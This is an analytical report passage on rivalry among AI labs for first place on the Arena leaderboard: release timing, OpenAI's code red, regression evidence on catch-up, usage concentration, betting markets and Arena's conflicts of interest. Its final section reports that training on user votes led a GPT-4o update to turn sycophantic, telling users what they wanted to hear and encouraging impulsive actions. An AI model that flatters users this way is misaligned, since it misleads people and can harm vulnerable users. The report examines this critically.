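If labs do not react to one another, the time until a lab's next release should not depend on whether a rival has just taken first place. A lab that does react might release sooner than usual after losing the lead, or launch just before a rival's expected release while it still holds the lead.

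Coincidences make it hard to detect whether labs are reacting to one another. If four labs each release a model every 90 days on unrelated schedules, about 22% of releases will be followed by another lab's within a week. A few examples of releases close together are therefore weak evidence of a reaction, and a fair test also has to count the releases that no other lab followed quickly.

The 15 releases in the table at the start of this section allow a rough check of whether labs timed releases in reaction to each other. Four pairs from different companies came within seven days of each other, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Random dates would produce about 2.8 such pairs on average, and four or more about 30% of the time. The dates are consistent with labs ignoring each other, although 15 releases are too few to rule out occasional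 reactions.

Even strong clustering of releases could have a cause other than labs reacting to each other, such as the arrival of a new generation of chips or a conference that several labs wanted to launch before. An internal schedule would be better evidence of a reaction if it showed that a lab had moved a launch from June to May after a rival's announcement.

A lab may react to a rival by changing its spending or safety work without changing its release dates. Detecting such a reaction requires budgets, testing records or accounts from people inside the lab, covering the periods before and after the rival's move.

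## Whether first place matters to labs, users and investors

Turnover can be a sign of a race only if labs care who is first. At the start of December 2025, about two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Arena, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The memo mentioned Arena, which is unusually direct evidence that a leading lab wants to be first there. But OpenAI had several other reasons for alarm, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the ranking.

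### OpenAI's code red

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, gives the fullest account. It reports that Altman told employees to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. His first priority was to make better use of "user signals", which include records of the answers ChatGPT's users prefer. As an example of the goal, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

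Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also postponed several projects it was counting on for revenue, including advertising. Moving staff and delaying revenue because of a rival is a much clearer sign of a race than quoting a good rank at a launch, as Meta did with Llama 4.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the rank. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had been drawing users since August, and the Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate customers. In October, a month before Gemini 3 appeared, OpenAI's executives had declared a "code orange" to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that it uses such declarations to concentrate on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

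Goldman (2025) recalled in Fortune that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Arena did not exist then, so a threat to a company's main product can cause this kind of alarm without a leaderboard. OpenAI would probably have reacted to Gemini 3 even if nobody had ranked it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*, the company brought the launch forward from later in the month in response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied this, telling reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it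 before the code red.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The code red cannot have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, but it could have brought forward the launch of a finished model, by 20 days at most if the original date was in December. Schechner and colleagues report that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the release and improve the model, which suggests that the date mattered to the executives.

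GPT-5.2 took first place on ECI but not on Arena, where Gemini 3 Pro led until Anthropic overtook it in February. OpenAI had not regained the lead on Arena's text leaderboard by the end of November 2026. A count of Arena's leaders therefore does not reflect the code red, although it is one of the best-documented reactions to a rival's model.

### Whether labs catch up where they are behind

Raman and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in Arena's scores. They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model with a better-scoring one. In each of eight categories of prompt, they compared the improvement with the old model's gap to the best rival. Their regression has the form:

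improvement = β × gap + developer's usual improvement in the category + category's usual improvement that quarter + error

They estimated β at 0.48 (standard error 0.117). A developer 30 points behind its best rival in mathematics would therefore improve by about 4.8 points more at its next release than if it had been 20 points behind (95% interval about 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and stronger in 2026 (β = 0.85) than in 2025 (β = 0.46).

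Luck could produce a similar pattern through regression to the mean. Suppose a model's true mathematics score is 1,450, but unlucky votes put it at 1,440, so its gap to the best rival looks 10 points too large. If its successor gets an accurate score, the improvement also looks 10 points too large, and the developer seems to have caught up.

Raman and colleagues used Arena's published margins of error to remove the effect of noisy votes, which lowered β only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 real battles at random into two halves and scored the same models in each, so any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be luck. Over 20 such splits, luck produced an average slope of 0.10, about a fifth of the observed one. The battles covered only three of the eight categories, but the check makes it unlikely that noisy votes explain the whole result.

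A weakness can also be real but temporary. If a training run leaves a model unusually poor at mathematics, its successor may improve regardless of what rivals do, and neither check would remove that effect.

The main regression also provides little evidence about whether labs were chasing the leader. Most developers face the same best rival in a given category and quarter, so their gaps differ mainly because their own scores differ. Raman and colleagues therefore ran a second regression that included the old model's score and the rival's score separately. When the old model scored 10 points higher, its successor scored 3.6 points higher. When the best rival scored 10 points higher, the new model scored 0.8 points lower, with an uncertainty range from about 3 points lower to 1.5 points higher.

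A rival's score in an area did not predict larger improvements there, so the data fit labs that fix their own weak points better than labs that respond to a particular competitor. Raman and colleagues warn that their results do not establish that leaderboards cause these patterns, because competition and model development change together. The regression also does not measure how labs react to losing first place, since a lab can close its gap in mathematics and still be fifth overall.

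### What users do when the leader changes

The same paper compares Arena's scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The data cover 408 models from January 2025 to September 2026 and measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens. Raman and colleagues could match only 213 of the models to Arena entries and treated the rest as outside that range, so the true share may be higher.

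Customers evidently prefer good models, but 150 points is a wide range. Arena's formula gives the leader about 70% of the votes against a model 150 points lower. In February 2026, GPT-5 was in 26th place but only 71 points behind the leader. The 70% figure therefore does not show that customers choose the first-place model.

Usage has also become less concentrated. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of models, which depends on each model's share of the tokens, s:

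effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Four models with a 25% share each give an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.4 and the effective number of developers by a factor of 2.7. If all customers had moved to each new leader, the effective number of models would have stayed close to 1 however often the leader changed.

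OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and software chooses the model for some of its requests. But its customers can switch models more easily than most AI customers. If they do not all switch to the top-ranked model, customers with long contracts and software built around one model are probably even less likely to do so.

Users have good reasons not to choose a model just because it ranks first. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon meant winning about 51% of the votes between the two, too small an advantage for most people to notice. A cheaper model may also do nearly as well as the leader, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on the Intelligence Index at about an eighth of the cost.

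Labs also have lasting strengths that an overall rank doesn't show. In Raman and colleagues' data, models from Google and Meta did relatively well in creative writing and in conversations with several turns, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic did relatively well at following instructions and answering long requests. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

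Some users prefer an older model. When GPT-5 took first place on Arena in August 2025, many ChatGPT users complained about its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). A lab that falls well behind could therefore lose customers quickly, even if trading places with a close rival does it little harm. This gives labs an incentive to stay near the top, but a weaker one than if they needed to be first.

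### Betting on first place

The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi offer monthly contracts that let people bet on which model or company will be first on Arena's text leaderboard. Each contract pays $1 if the stated outcome happens, so a price of 97 cents implies a probability of about 97%.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives these results and trading volumes, grouped here by winning company:

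| Months | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 – January 2026 | Google | $87.9 million | $3.5 million |
| February – September 2026 | Anthropic | $109.7 million | $8.3 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.1 million |

The winning company changed only twice in 15 months, because a monthly check misses short leads such as Grok 4.1's one-day lead in November 2025.

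Polymarket traders bet on which company will be first, while Kalshi traders bet on which model will be. A bet on Google at Polymarket wins if any Google model is first, but a bet on Carbon at Kalshi loses if Argon overtakes it. Kalshi lists only some models, and none of those it listed won in July, September or October 2026.

For December 2026, both sites use Arena's ranking without style control, so their leader can differ from the one on the default board. In August 2026, for example, Kalshi paid out on Claude Opus 5 while Claude Fable 5 led the default ranking. Scores also differ between the two rankings. Carbon had 1,539 points without style control on 24 November, while IT之家 reported 1,527 on the default board for the week before.

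The rules turn statistical ties into outright wins. Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, break a tie for first place by the higher score, then the number of votes, then the earlier release. Polymarket uses unrounded scores and, as a last resort, the alphabetical order of the companies, according to the contract text on the data site Struct. A lead of a tenth of a point could therefore decide who gets paid.

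The time of day can also matter. In December, Kalshi checks the board at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket checks it at noon. Polymarket's September contract paid out for Anthropic, although Google's Argon joined the board on 30 September and took first place in the default ranking. Argon may have arrived after the check, or it may not yet have led the ranking without style control.

Trading volume is a poor measure of how contested the lead is. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025, when Google won as it had the month before. In October 2026, when the winner changed, volume was only $4.2 million. These figures count a contract each time it changes hands, so they overstate how much traders stood to lose.

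People use betting markets on the rank because they enjoy betting on it or think they can predict it. A trader would care about first place even if no customer or lab did, because the contract pays out on it. Investors in the labs have other concerns. According to Axios, OpenAI investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman about revenue projections, and Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

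Betting gives people a financial reason to manipulate the board or exploit private information. Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per contract for each member, above which an exchange can question a trader about a position. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. Those bets concerned a release date, but an employee who had seen the private score of an unreleased model would have a similar advantage in a bet on rank.

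### Arena's income from the labs it ranks

Labs also pay Arena itself. According to The Next Web, sales of Arena's evaluation service reached an annual rate of $30 million in December 2025 and more than tripled in the next six months. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

This spending shows that labs value information about what people prefer. It is weaker evidence that they value first place, because a company that sells a chatbot would want this information even if Arena published no ranking. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as companies that hire people to judge and correct models' answers during training. One of them, Mercor, had annualized revenue of more than $1 billion in 2026, about ten times Arena's.

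The sales give Arena a conflict of interest. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Arena's prices depend on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses, so its income rises when labs test more. The strict limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues requested could therefore reduce Arena's sales.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep rules that suit heavy testers, which is a more realistic concern than a lab buying a better rank. OpenAI is a customer but has not led the text board since 2025. Readers have few ways to check Arena's results against similar votes elsewhere, because Yupp, its only direct competitor, shut down in March 2026.

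### Rank and safety decisions

Supporting the safety argument requires a case in which a lab lost first place and then tested its next model less. The code red is the closest candidate, but neither Schechner and colleagues nor Kahn reports that OpenAI shortened its safety tests for GPT-5.2. The employees who asked for a later release wanted to improve the model, which may or may not have included safety work. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed", but Kahn reports no testing times to compare with those for earlier models.

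There is some disputed evidence that competition with Gemini 3 brought a release forward. These accounts contain no evidence that it cut safety testing, but outsiders rarely see a lab's testing schedule and could easily miss a week cut from it. Altman has said publicly that safety should come first, telling Time magazine in August 2026 that getting it right was "more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. This does not show what OpenAI does when a rival takes the lead.

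A better-documented risk comes from training models to win votes. OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on user signals before its release in May 2024. In the article Low reposted, people who worked on the model say versions trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. One did far better than expected when OpenAI tested it anonymously on Arena, and GPT-4o went on to take first place. OpenAI kept using the method for later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

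On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

Expert testers thought the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI relied on its own user trials, so this is not a case of a lab lowering its standards to regain first place on Arena. However, Arena also rewards answers that people like at first sight.

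The consequences may have included delusions and mania, which some users developed during long conversations with GPT-4o. Families of users who became delusional or died by suicide have sued OpenAI. The company and some observers say it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

In a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to rely more on user signals again and gave first place on Arena as an example of the intended result. He believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals, and the company says it has changed its training so that user feedback does not carry too much weight.
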